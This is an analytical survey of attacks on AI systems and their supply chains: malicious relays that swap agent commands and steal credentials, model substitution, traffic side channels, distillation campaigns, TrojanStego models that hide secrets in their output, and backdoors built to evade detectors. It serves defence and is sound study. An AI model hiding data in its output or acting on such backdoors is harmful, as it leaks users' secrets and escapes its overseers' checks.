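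Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, who read the full study, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment. They ran every returned command and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers also sent decoy credentials through the routers, including keys to Amazon's cloud service AWS and to a small cryptocurrency wallet, to see if anyone used them.

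| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a command or software package with a malicious one | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the replacement behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a decoy AWS credential after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

The sample of 28 paid routers is too small to tell whether they are safer than free ones. In the data, 3.6% of paid routers and 2% of free routers altered commands, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.1% to 18% and 0.9% to 3.9%, respectively. No paid router misused an AWS credential, but if paid routers did so at the same rate as free ones, a sample of 28 would still include no cases about 30% of the time.

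The sample also wasn't random. It covered cheap, resold access, mostly in Chinese-language communities, and left out enterprise and invitation-only services, so the 2% is not an estimate of the risk of using a large company's cloud service.

The counts are minimums for the routers in the sample, because some may have had triggers that the tests never activated, or may have copied credentials without using them. One malicious router behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so a test of 40 requests would have missed it. Another acted maliciously only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in certain programming languages. The researchers counted only malicious commands and packages, so the study gives no estimate of how often routers alter ordinary prose.

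An honest relay can also be part of a chain that includes a dishonest one. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and strangers began sending other people's traffic through them. The decoys received 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex from 398 projects or machines, and the sessions exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have run its own commands on those machines. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) also reports that attacks by relays are particularly effective against agents in their most autonomous mode.

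### Attacks on companies' own gateways

A company can avoid strangers' relays by running its own, usually called a gateway, with open-source software such as LiteLLM. The gateway holds the company's API keys for every provider it uses, which makes it worth attacking.

Microsoft's August 2026 account, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), describes attackers who exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, gave themselves lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft's summary of the attacks does not mention altered responses. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a similar pattern on decoy servers set up by the security firm Wiz, listing credential theft, cryptomining, command execution and prompt injection.

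These reports are therefore not evidence that attackers rewrite answers at hacked gateways. But an attacker who fully controls a gateway could rewrite them, and control is sometimes easy to get. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 294 of the 3,074 gateways in a Wiz survey accepted the software's example administrator key.

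### When the provider is dishonest

A provider can change the response before it reaches any relay. It can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one, insert promotion for a product, or return text that no model wrote. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes downgraded service, embedded bias and fabricated outputs among the threats from cloud providers. A relay can also forward requests to a cheaper model, so the answer doesn't come from the advertised model even though that model's weights are intact.

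Control over how a server selects each token can also weaken a model's safeguards, as Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategic Deflection*.

A mismatch between the promised and the delivered model does not prove fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. The paper also mentions a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers substantially worse for weeks before the company noticed.

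### What a client can tell from the text

Comparing the response the provider sent with the one the client received would reveal any change by a relay, but normally neither side has both copies. The client can only judge whether the response looks suspicious.

Screening commands works fairly well against crude attacks. Crosley reports that in simulated tests by Liu, Shou and colleagues, a detector that looked for unusual commands flagged 89% of simple replacements, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. With false positives limited to 1%, it caught only 43.5%. A rule that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages stopped every replacement, with 1% false positives. But attackers who knew about the rule could always get around it, for example by hosting their program on an approved site.

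Small changes to code are much harder to spot. Luo and colleagues simulated a relay that weakened the security of otherwise working code. Of the altered programming exercise solutions that passed the visible tests, 99.7% contained the weakness. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best content detector caught 30% of the altered solutions and 9% of the altered repairs to Django, a web framework.

Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that altered responses can sometimes be distinguished from genuine ones afterwards, although the researchers argue that nobody can do this. They compared collections of responses with the model's genuine output, using a statistical test set to raise false alarms 5% of the time. The test flagged 54.2% of the runs in which the relay had disguised its changes. However, such a test needs many responses and a trustworthy source of genuine ones, and the agent may have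 already run the malicious command by the time the test raises an alarm.

Similar comparisons can reveal a substituted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes one for clients who can run an authentic copy of the model. For each prompt, the client gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the local copy assigns it. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, while a different model tends to produce too many high or low ranks.

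A dishonest service can make this harder by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time. If it does so for a share q of requests, chosen at random, the total variation distance between the promised and delivered answers is

q × TV(P₀, P₁),

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of answers from the promised and the cheaper model. Because of the inverse-square rule for sample sizes, a service that cheats on one request in ten might require about 100 times as many samples as one that always cheats.

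Promotion is hard to recognise in a single answer because a genuine model might recommend the same product. A client can find that a fabricated answer is false by checking other sources, but this doesn't prove tampering, because models also make mistakes. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* concludes that detection alone can't solve the problem and that defences must also suit the interests of users, relays and providers.

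### Responses signed by the provider

Developers can sign model files, and a provider could sign responses in a similar way. The difficulty is that honest relays often rearrange a response's fields or change its spacing, which would invalidate a signature on the exact text. Luo and colleagues' scheme, sign-c, therefore signs only the parts that determine what the agent does:

1. Software at the provider puts the tool calls c into a standard form κ(c), which keeps their order, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped, but ignores formatting.
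2. It does the same for the request q, hashes both and combines the hashes with the session s and turn number t:

   b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))).

3. It signs b with the provider's private key.
4. A small program on the user's computer recalculates b from the request it sent and the response it received, then checks the signature with the provider's public key.
5. If anything doesn't match, the program rejects the response before the agent can act on it.

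The session and turn numbers prevent a relay from reusing an old signed command. A relay might also remove the signature, so the user's program must be set up beforehand to require one. The user has to learn that the provider signs its responses, and get the public key, by a route that the relay doesn't control.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 genuine ones. With a sample of that size, it could still wrongly reject up to about 0.4% of genuine responses. The scheme added about 3 milliseconds to responses that typically took 17.8 seconds. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not relays that convert between providers' formats or reassemble responses that arrive in pieces.

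The signature doesn't cover prose, so a relay could still add an advertisement or change a medical answer. It also can't reveal that a dishonest provider has substituted a cheaper model, because the provider can sign that model's answer too. Crosley reports that Liu, Shou and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

### A relay that its owner can't read

Trusted hardware can protect the whole response without the provider's help. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the part of a relay that handles readable messages inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The relay's operator still manages accounts and billing, but sees only encrypted messages and a few details such as their length and timing.

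Before sending a request, the client's software queries the enclave to check which program it is running. The hardware returns a hash of that program, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, together with the enclave's own encryption key. The client compares the hash with that of a trusted program and does not send the request if they differ.

This system, AEGIS, blocked all four types of relay attack in the tests and added about 6 milliseconds per request. The hash proves which program is running but not that the program is safe, so somebody has to inspect the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make inspection easier. When they planted ten faults in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

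AEGIS assumes an honest provider and sound hardware. Xie and colleagues don't consider side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from physical effects such as its power use. The client also has to require an enclave, because an ordinary relay can operate without one.

### Checking that the right model wrote the answer

To catch a dishonest provider, a client or an independent auditor has to check the computation itself. But rerunning the same model on the same prompt often gives a different answer, even when the provider is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

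Token-DiFR, the paper's main method, allows for these differences. The provider and verifier first agree on the weights, precision, sampling settings and a random seed, which is a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence each time.

1. At each step, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The provider uses the seed to generate a random number gᵢ for each token and chooses the token with the highest total

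   zᵢ = ℓᵢ + τgᵢ,

   where τ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the text is. The distribution of gᵢ makes this equivalent to drawing a token from the model's probabilities.

2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, which takes much less time than writing the answer again.

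3. The verifier uses the same seed to regenerate the random numbers and find the token it would have chosen. For each position, it calculates

   d = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token).

   If the tokens match, d is zero.

4. The verifier caps very large values of d, averages over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

For example, suppose the verifier calculates totals of 7.31 for "blue" and 7.30 for "green", and the provider wrote "green". The difference, d, is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider's token's total were 4.20, d would be 3.11, and rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

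Honest providers' tokens matched verifiers' tokens more than 98% of the time. Token-DiFR needed as few as 300 output tokens to detect a model whose weights the provider had compressed to 4 bits, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's temporary working data at lower precision, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for the two 8-billion-parameter models in the tests.

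Differences between machines caused more trouble for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested. When honest runs came from two types of NVIDIA chip, the basic version of the method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it could when both sides used the same chips and software. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest software package out of the main comparison because its results differed from the reference about as much as results produced with the lower-precision working data. The verifier has to decide how much difference to accept, and a dishonest provider can hide changes within that margin.

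The shared seed makes cheating harder because, without it, a verifier can check only whether each token was reasonably probable. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could defeat such a check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average score looked normal, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

Token-DiFR adds no computation for the provider, but the verifier needs the weights and hardware that can run them. Customers can therefore use it for open-weight models, while checking a closed model requires an auditor whom the provider trusts with the weights. To save work, the verifier can check a random sample of responses. If it checks 1% of them, and each check is decisive, it has a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 300 responses but only a 1% chance of catching a single altered one. The method is better at detecting systematic substitution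 than a single malicious command.

Another method, TOPLOC, compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations but doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could therefore write an advertisement, run it through the correct model and produce a valid fingerprint. With *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the client needs no GPU. The provider commits to its internal calculations with a short cryptographic tag and later proves selected parts. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the client's check took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. The method requires a trusted party to set up the system, and checking only selected layers can miss some changes.

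AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, can check closed models. The provider records hashes of intermediate results, and the client chooses which parts an enclave on the provider's side recalculates, so the weights stay private. The enclave also has to allow for rounding differences. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the weights, but they are still far too slow. Figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues imply about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

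### How far a malicious relay reaches

Customers voluntarily give a relay operator a position on the network that an outsider would find hard to get. Setting up a cheap service may be enough to attract them. The operator can then alter the responses sent to every customer, or only those sent to a few valuable ones.

Spreading the attack across many customers also makes it harder for each of them to notice. If a relay handles a million responses a day and alters one in 10,000, it alters 100 a day, but a customer who receives 200 responses a day will get an altered one only about every 50 days. If the provider signed its responses, the first altered response would fail the signature check. Without signatures, a malicious relay could go undetected for months, though nobody has measured how long such relays usually last.

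An attack on gateway software can reach many relays at once, but it may be easier to discover. In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it stole credentials and could load more code from elsewhere. It was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials. The attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company had removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key.

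Customers who discover that a relay is malicious can stop using it immediately, but they also have to replace every credential that passed through it. Any malicious package their agents installed stays on their machines until somebody removes it.

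## Information taken from a model's outputs

A relay can read a customer's messages because it sits at one end of each encrypted connection. An internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can't read them, but can see the size and timing of each encrypted packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that packet sizes and timing can be enough to guess what somebody is asking a chatbot about.

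### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text but preserves its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

The packets therefore reveal roughly how long each piece of the answer is, and the time between packets shows how quickly the model wrote it. Earlier researchers had used token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of whole answers. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried only to tell whether a conversation was about one particular topic.

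The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, keeping a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

The classifiers separated the two groups well, but few real conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the classifiers' precision, the share of alarms that are true, if about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. The table shows the results when the observer catches 5%, 20% or 50% of the target conversations.

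| Model | 5% caught | 20% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% when the attack caught a fifth of the target conversations. But these projections seem to rest on fairly few ordinary conversations. The 10.5% projected for GPT-4.1 mini corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.043%, or one false alarm in about 2,340 conversations, which is a fifth of the Quora questions. A precision of 100% therefore probably means no false alarms in a test of about 2,340 conversations, and the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%.

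At that rate, an observer who watched a million conversations and caught 20 of the 100 on the topic would also flag about 1,280 others, so only 1.5% of the alarms would be true. The researchers repeated their tests with five random splits of the data, so the evidence may be somewhat stronger than this, but they warn readers to interpret the projections conservatively. The Quora questions may also have been too easy to tell apart from the target. A question about whether tax evasion is illegal, for example, would probably produce an answer shaped much like those on the target topic.

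However, an observer can watch the same person more than once. If a person asks about money laundering in both of two conversations or in neither, and the classifier's errors are independent, a second alarm would raise the probability that the person asked about it from 1.5% to about 70%. The classifiers also improved when McDonald and Bar Or trained them on more data.

### What the providers changed

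The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score, which combines precision and recall (the true-positive rate), from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current techniques, but better classifiers could change that.

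They also simulated two other fixes on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding dummy packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically required two to three times as much traffic. GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

Random padding disguises packet sizes but does not change their timing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studies a related attack that uses encrypted traffic to identify which model a customer is using. Rewriting the prompts lowered the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and the study concludes that a good defence has to disguise the whole traffic pattern. Sending packets of one size at a constant rate would do this, but it would waste bandwidth and slow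 the answers.

### Why the victim has nothing to detect

The observer in Whisper Leak is passive, meaning that they copy packets without adding, delaying or changing any. The records of the user and the provider are the same whether or not somebody is listening. In the notation used earlier, P₀ and P₁ are identical, so their total variation distance is 0 and

T − F ≤ 0.

No detector that uses those records can do better than guessing, even if the provider logs everything. More records don't help, because a million identical records are no more informative than one.

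An active attacker sends prompts that appear in the provider's logs, where an unusual series of them might raise suspicion. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which the attacker sends prompts to a server that the victim also uses. An unusually fast answer suggests that the server recently handled a similar prompt and stored some of the work.

A provider can't wait for signs of a passive observer before protecting its users, though somebody might still discover the observer's equipment or notice that a government knows more than it should. Fixes such as padding also don't protect traffic that an observer has already recorded.

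### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without permission, and get an imitation of the model without stealing its weights.

An ordinary account gives enough access to collect a model's answers, because the provider sells them. But each answer shows only how the model handles one prompt, so a developer who wants to copy the model's programming skill needs examples from many different tasks.

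In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes more campaigns, some much larger.

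| Company accused | Exchanges | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
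| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

### How volume exposes a campaign

A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful, data-driven analysis, which any business might send. The company became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

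Anthropic also looked for links between accounts. In the DeepSeek case, accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. In other cases, Anthropic used internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and sometimes compared findings with other companies that had seen the same activity.

These links matter because the number of requests needed for detection scales with the inverse square of the difference between distillation requests and ordinary traffic. If that difference were a total variation distance of 0.01, an invented figure, reliable detection would take on the order of 10,000 requests. The accounts in the February report averaged only about 670 exchanges each, too few to judge one account alone. But if a shared credit card linked 15 of them, the provider could examine about 10,000 exchanges together.

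Copiers try to break these links, often by using proxy services that resell access to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. By the same rule, this dilution greatly increases the number of requests the provider needs to examine.

Moonshot's later campaign was better disguised, if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. With so few requests per account, all from people with real tasks, no single account would have stood out by the number or wording of its requests.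 By comparison, Alibaba's accounts sent about 850 requests each on the busiest day, and its system added the same instruction to every one.

A copier can buy a model's outputs instead of querying it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that people used to reach Claude. Buying a transcript adds nothing to Anthropic's logs, so the buyer is as passive as the observer in Whisper Leak. But SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, which may be how Anthropic found out about the purchases.

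### Disputed accusations

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. It reports, for example, that request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. However, it has described this evidence but has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

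The US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. At least one date in the advisory looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

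China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry also called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. That argument defends distillation as a practice but doesn't help settle whether these campaigns took place.

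In late September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the private reasoning that its models write before answering. The operators, who had begun by early July, manipulated the models through ordinary interactions, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

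### Stopping a campaign that is already running

Early detection can limit how much a copier collects. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But banning accounts often only moves the requests to other accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the requests quickly shifted to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

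The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to users suspected of copying the model, so that the answers are less useful for training. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without being told. Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for its own detectors.

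Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. An attacker could therefore still benefit from a smaller campaign, which could be harder to detect because it sends less traffic.

The victims include users as well as the developer. When companies forwarded their users' conversations to Claude, they exposed names, email addresses and company data to a third party. Anthropic reports that one request relayed by DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

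### Private data hidden in ordinary text

The third attack takes information from the people who run a model. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model to hide private details from its input in the text it writes. The attacker uploads the model as a useful tool, perhaps for summarising documents or answering emails. A company downloads it and uses it on confidential material. The attacker then recovers the details from the company's published reports or from its reply to a harmless email.

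At many points in a text, several words would work equally well. The fine-tuning teaches the model to choose the word at some of these points based on the secret, using a pattern the attacker knows. Anyone who knows the pattern can recover the secret from the text, while other readers see an ordinary answer.

To set up this attack, the attacker must alter a model's weights and persuade somebody to run the model. The attacker can then collect the secret just by reading the model's output, without access to the victim's prompts, computer or network.

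Meier and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama and Ministral. Each secret was four letters long, or 32 bits, and took 32 tokens of output to transmit. The table shows how often they recovered the whole secret from one answer, for secrets that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 87.4% | 56.1% |
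| Ministral 8B | 78.0% | 59.7% |

A majority vote over three answers containing the same secret raised Ministral's result from 78% to 97%. An attacker who reads a single published report wouldn't have this advantage.

The secret was also easy for the model to find, because the prompt labelled it as a key. When the researchers surrounded the secret with long unrelated text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71% (guessing would give 50%). For secrets of 40 to 64 bits, 80% to 89% of the bits were correct, so most of these secrets would have contained errors.

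The method can carry little data. At one bit per token and eight bits per character, a 2,000-character page would take 16,000 tokens of output, or roughly 12,000 words. The method is therefore better suited to a short password than to a document, though even a 12-character password would take 96 bits, more than the researchers tested.

### Could anyone spot the hidden message?

In a test by Meier and colleagues, people could usually identify answers from the altered models, which seems to contradict the abstract's claim that these models can evade human detection. Three people judged 200 separate answers, half of them from an altered model. By majority vote, they classified 79% of the Llama answers and 80% of the Ministral answers correctly. When they saw a clean and an altered answer side by side, they picked out the altered one 91% of the time for Llama and 86% for Ministral. Odd spellings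 and capital letters often helped them identify the altered answers.

Because half the separate answers were clean, accuracy A converts directly into the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates:

T − F = 2A − 1 = 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58.

The total variation distance between clean and altered answers must be at least about this large, allowing for sampling error. But these readers knew that some answers came from an altered model, and an employee skimming an email would probably notice less. The researchers ran no automated tests for hidden messages, which might have done better than people.

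Another warning sign was that Llama's scores fell by 11.3% on two general benchmarks. On a test of following precise instructions, Llama's score fell by up to 19.4% and Ministral's by 55.3%. The behaviour also has no rare trigger, so a tester can see it without having to guess one. But an attacker could advertise the model for a specialised task that few people test.

The hidden behaviour was easier to remove than many backdoors. After further training on about 1,500 clean examples, the researchers could no longer recover a complete secret, and after 7,000 the recovered bits were no more accurate than random guesses. Rewording the output also prevents recovery if it changes enough of the text. Light editing may not, because the model repeats the secret, so a long enough unedited passage still contains a copy.

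### The three attacks compared

| | Whisper Leak | Distillation | TrojanStego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sight of encrypted traffic | Ordinary queries, usually millions | Supplying an altered model, then sight of its output |
| Evidence | None in the user's or provider's records | Linked accounts and repeated prompts in the provider's logs | Odd wording, lower test scores and changed weights |
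| What leaks | The topic of a conversation | The model's skills, and sometimes customers' data | Short secrets from the input |
| Who is exposed | Anyone whose traffic the observer can see | The developer, and users whose requests are forwarded | Organisations that run the altered model |
| Best defence | Disguising packet sizes and timing | Linking accounts and blocking them together | Further training or thorough rewording |

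A developer that discovers a distillation campaign halfway through can still prevent much of the loss, because the copier needs many answers. The other two attacks can do their damage in a single conversation. If a company has already sent an email with a password hidden in it, finding the altered model the next day won't undo the leak, but the company can still change the password. Someone whose government has learned that they asked about a forbidden subject has no similar remedy.

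## Does more access make an attack harder to detect?

The table lists nine attacks from the earlier sections, roughly in order of the access they need. The order is a judgement, as are most entries for reach and dwell time, which researchers have rarely measured.

| Attack | Minimum access | What changes | Who could detect it, and with what | Reach | Dwell time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
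| Injection by email | An address to write to | The model's input | The operator, from logged prompts and emails | Usually one user at a time | Minutes to days | Shown in a live product |
| Poisoned web pages | Ability to publish text | Weights, through training | The developer, from the training data; anyone with the weights, by scanning | Everyone whose use includes the trigger | The life of the model | Laboratory models; one reported case |
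| Unauthorised distillation | Ordinary accounts, often thousands | Nothing in the model | The provider, from linked account records | The developer and some users | Weeks to months | Accusations by providers and US agencies |
| Flipped memory bits | Time on the same GPU | Weights in memory | The operator, from test questions, error counts or a hash of the memory | Users of one machine | Until the model reloads | Shown on real hardware |
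| Reading encrypted traffic | Sight of the packets | Nothing | Nobody, from the user's or provider's records | Anyone on the watched network | Unlimited | Tests on 28 models |
| Malicious relay | Customers who choose the relay | The response | The customer, if the provider signs responses | All the relay's customers | Possibly months | Nine found among 428 relays |
| Malicious model file | An account on a model repository | The chat template and extra data | Anyone who inspects the whole file | Everyone who downloads and uses it | Days, in one known case | Real attack |
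| Edited neurons | Write access to a checkpoint, or a repository account | A few weights | Anyone with the original's hash; less reliably, anyone with the weights | Everyone who runs that copy | Months, if nobody compares files | Laboratory models |
| Cryptographic backdoor | Usually control of training or its random numbers | Weights | Under certain assumptions, nobody with only the weights and limited computing power | All the supplier's customers | The life of the model | Proofs and small experiments |

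Detectability doesn't depend only on access, since the attacks don't get steadily harder to detect from the top of the table to the bottom. The only attack that leaves no evidence in the defender's records is in the middle, and a simple file comparison exposes one of those near the bottom. Still, there are good reasons to think that more access makes an attack harder to detect.

### What more access gives an attacker

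A prompt injection has to appear in the model's input, and Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender can try to filter it there. But harmless text, such as a file path or a date, can trigger a backdoor, leaving nothing suspicious in the input for a filter to detect.

An attacker who controls training can also make the backdoor depend on two triggers. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding agent that misbehaves only when it sees signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name. If each trigger appeared independently in one test in 1,000, both would appear in one test in a million. Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political bias much easier to detect, because a tester can see it without finding any trigger.

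More access can also let the attacker practise against the defences. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone inside a company could study its data filters and write poisoned examples that get past them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a similar attacker mathematically. This attacker trains the model to minimise

B + λD,

where B measures how badly the backdoor works, and D measures how far the model's internal activity differs from that of a clean model. The number λ sets how much the attacker cares about looking normal. The attacker knows how the detector works but not which prompts the defender will run, so D is only an estimate of what the defender will see. Someone who can only send emails can't use this method, because it requires control of the training.

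An insider may also be able to replace the reference hash and delete the logs, which would disable an otherwise reliable check.

More generally, an attacker who gains more access without being noticed can still use every method they had before, so their least detectable option must be at least as hard to detect as before, though they may not choose it. More access also can't make an attack harder to detect if it was already undetectable, as when someone only copies encrypted packets.

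### How access can give the attacker away

Breaking into a developer's systems can leave evidence before the attack on the model even begins. The chance of staying undetected is

P(nobody notices the break-in) × P(nobody notices the attack, given the break-in).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a 50% chance of getting in unnoticed and that the edited model then has a 98% chance of escaping detection. The intruder stays hidden 49% of the time. An outsider whose poisoned web page has a 90% chance of escaping detection is more likely to stay hidden, even though the page is easier to detect than the edit. Banerjee and Aarne add that insiders risk prosecution and governments risk retaliation, which may deter some of them. This objection doesn't apply to a supplier who uploads an altered model under their own account, because they don't have to break into anything.

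The parts of a system that only a privileged attacker can reach are often the easiest to check. Comparing hashes reveals any change to a released checkpoint, and crude damage to the weights is obvious even without a hash. An email, which anyone can send, is harder to check because there is no correct version to compare it with.

Two attacks in the table, reading encrypted traffic and poisoning public data, need little access and are hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne report a real case of data poisoning. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and this let users bypass the model's restrictions. He acted alone and didn't need access to the company's systems. He published an account of what he had done, so the case doesn't show how long a secretive attacker could have gone unnoticed.

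Better filters might not expose such an attack. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could succeed by publishing around 250,000 documents, even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text from 100 trillion tokens of training data. Their estimate assumes that a few hundred surviving documents would be enough at that scale, which nobody has tested.

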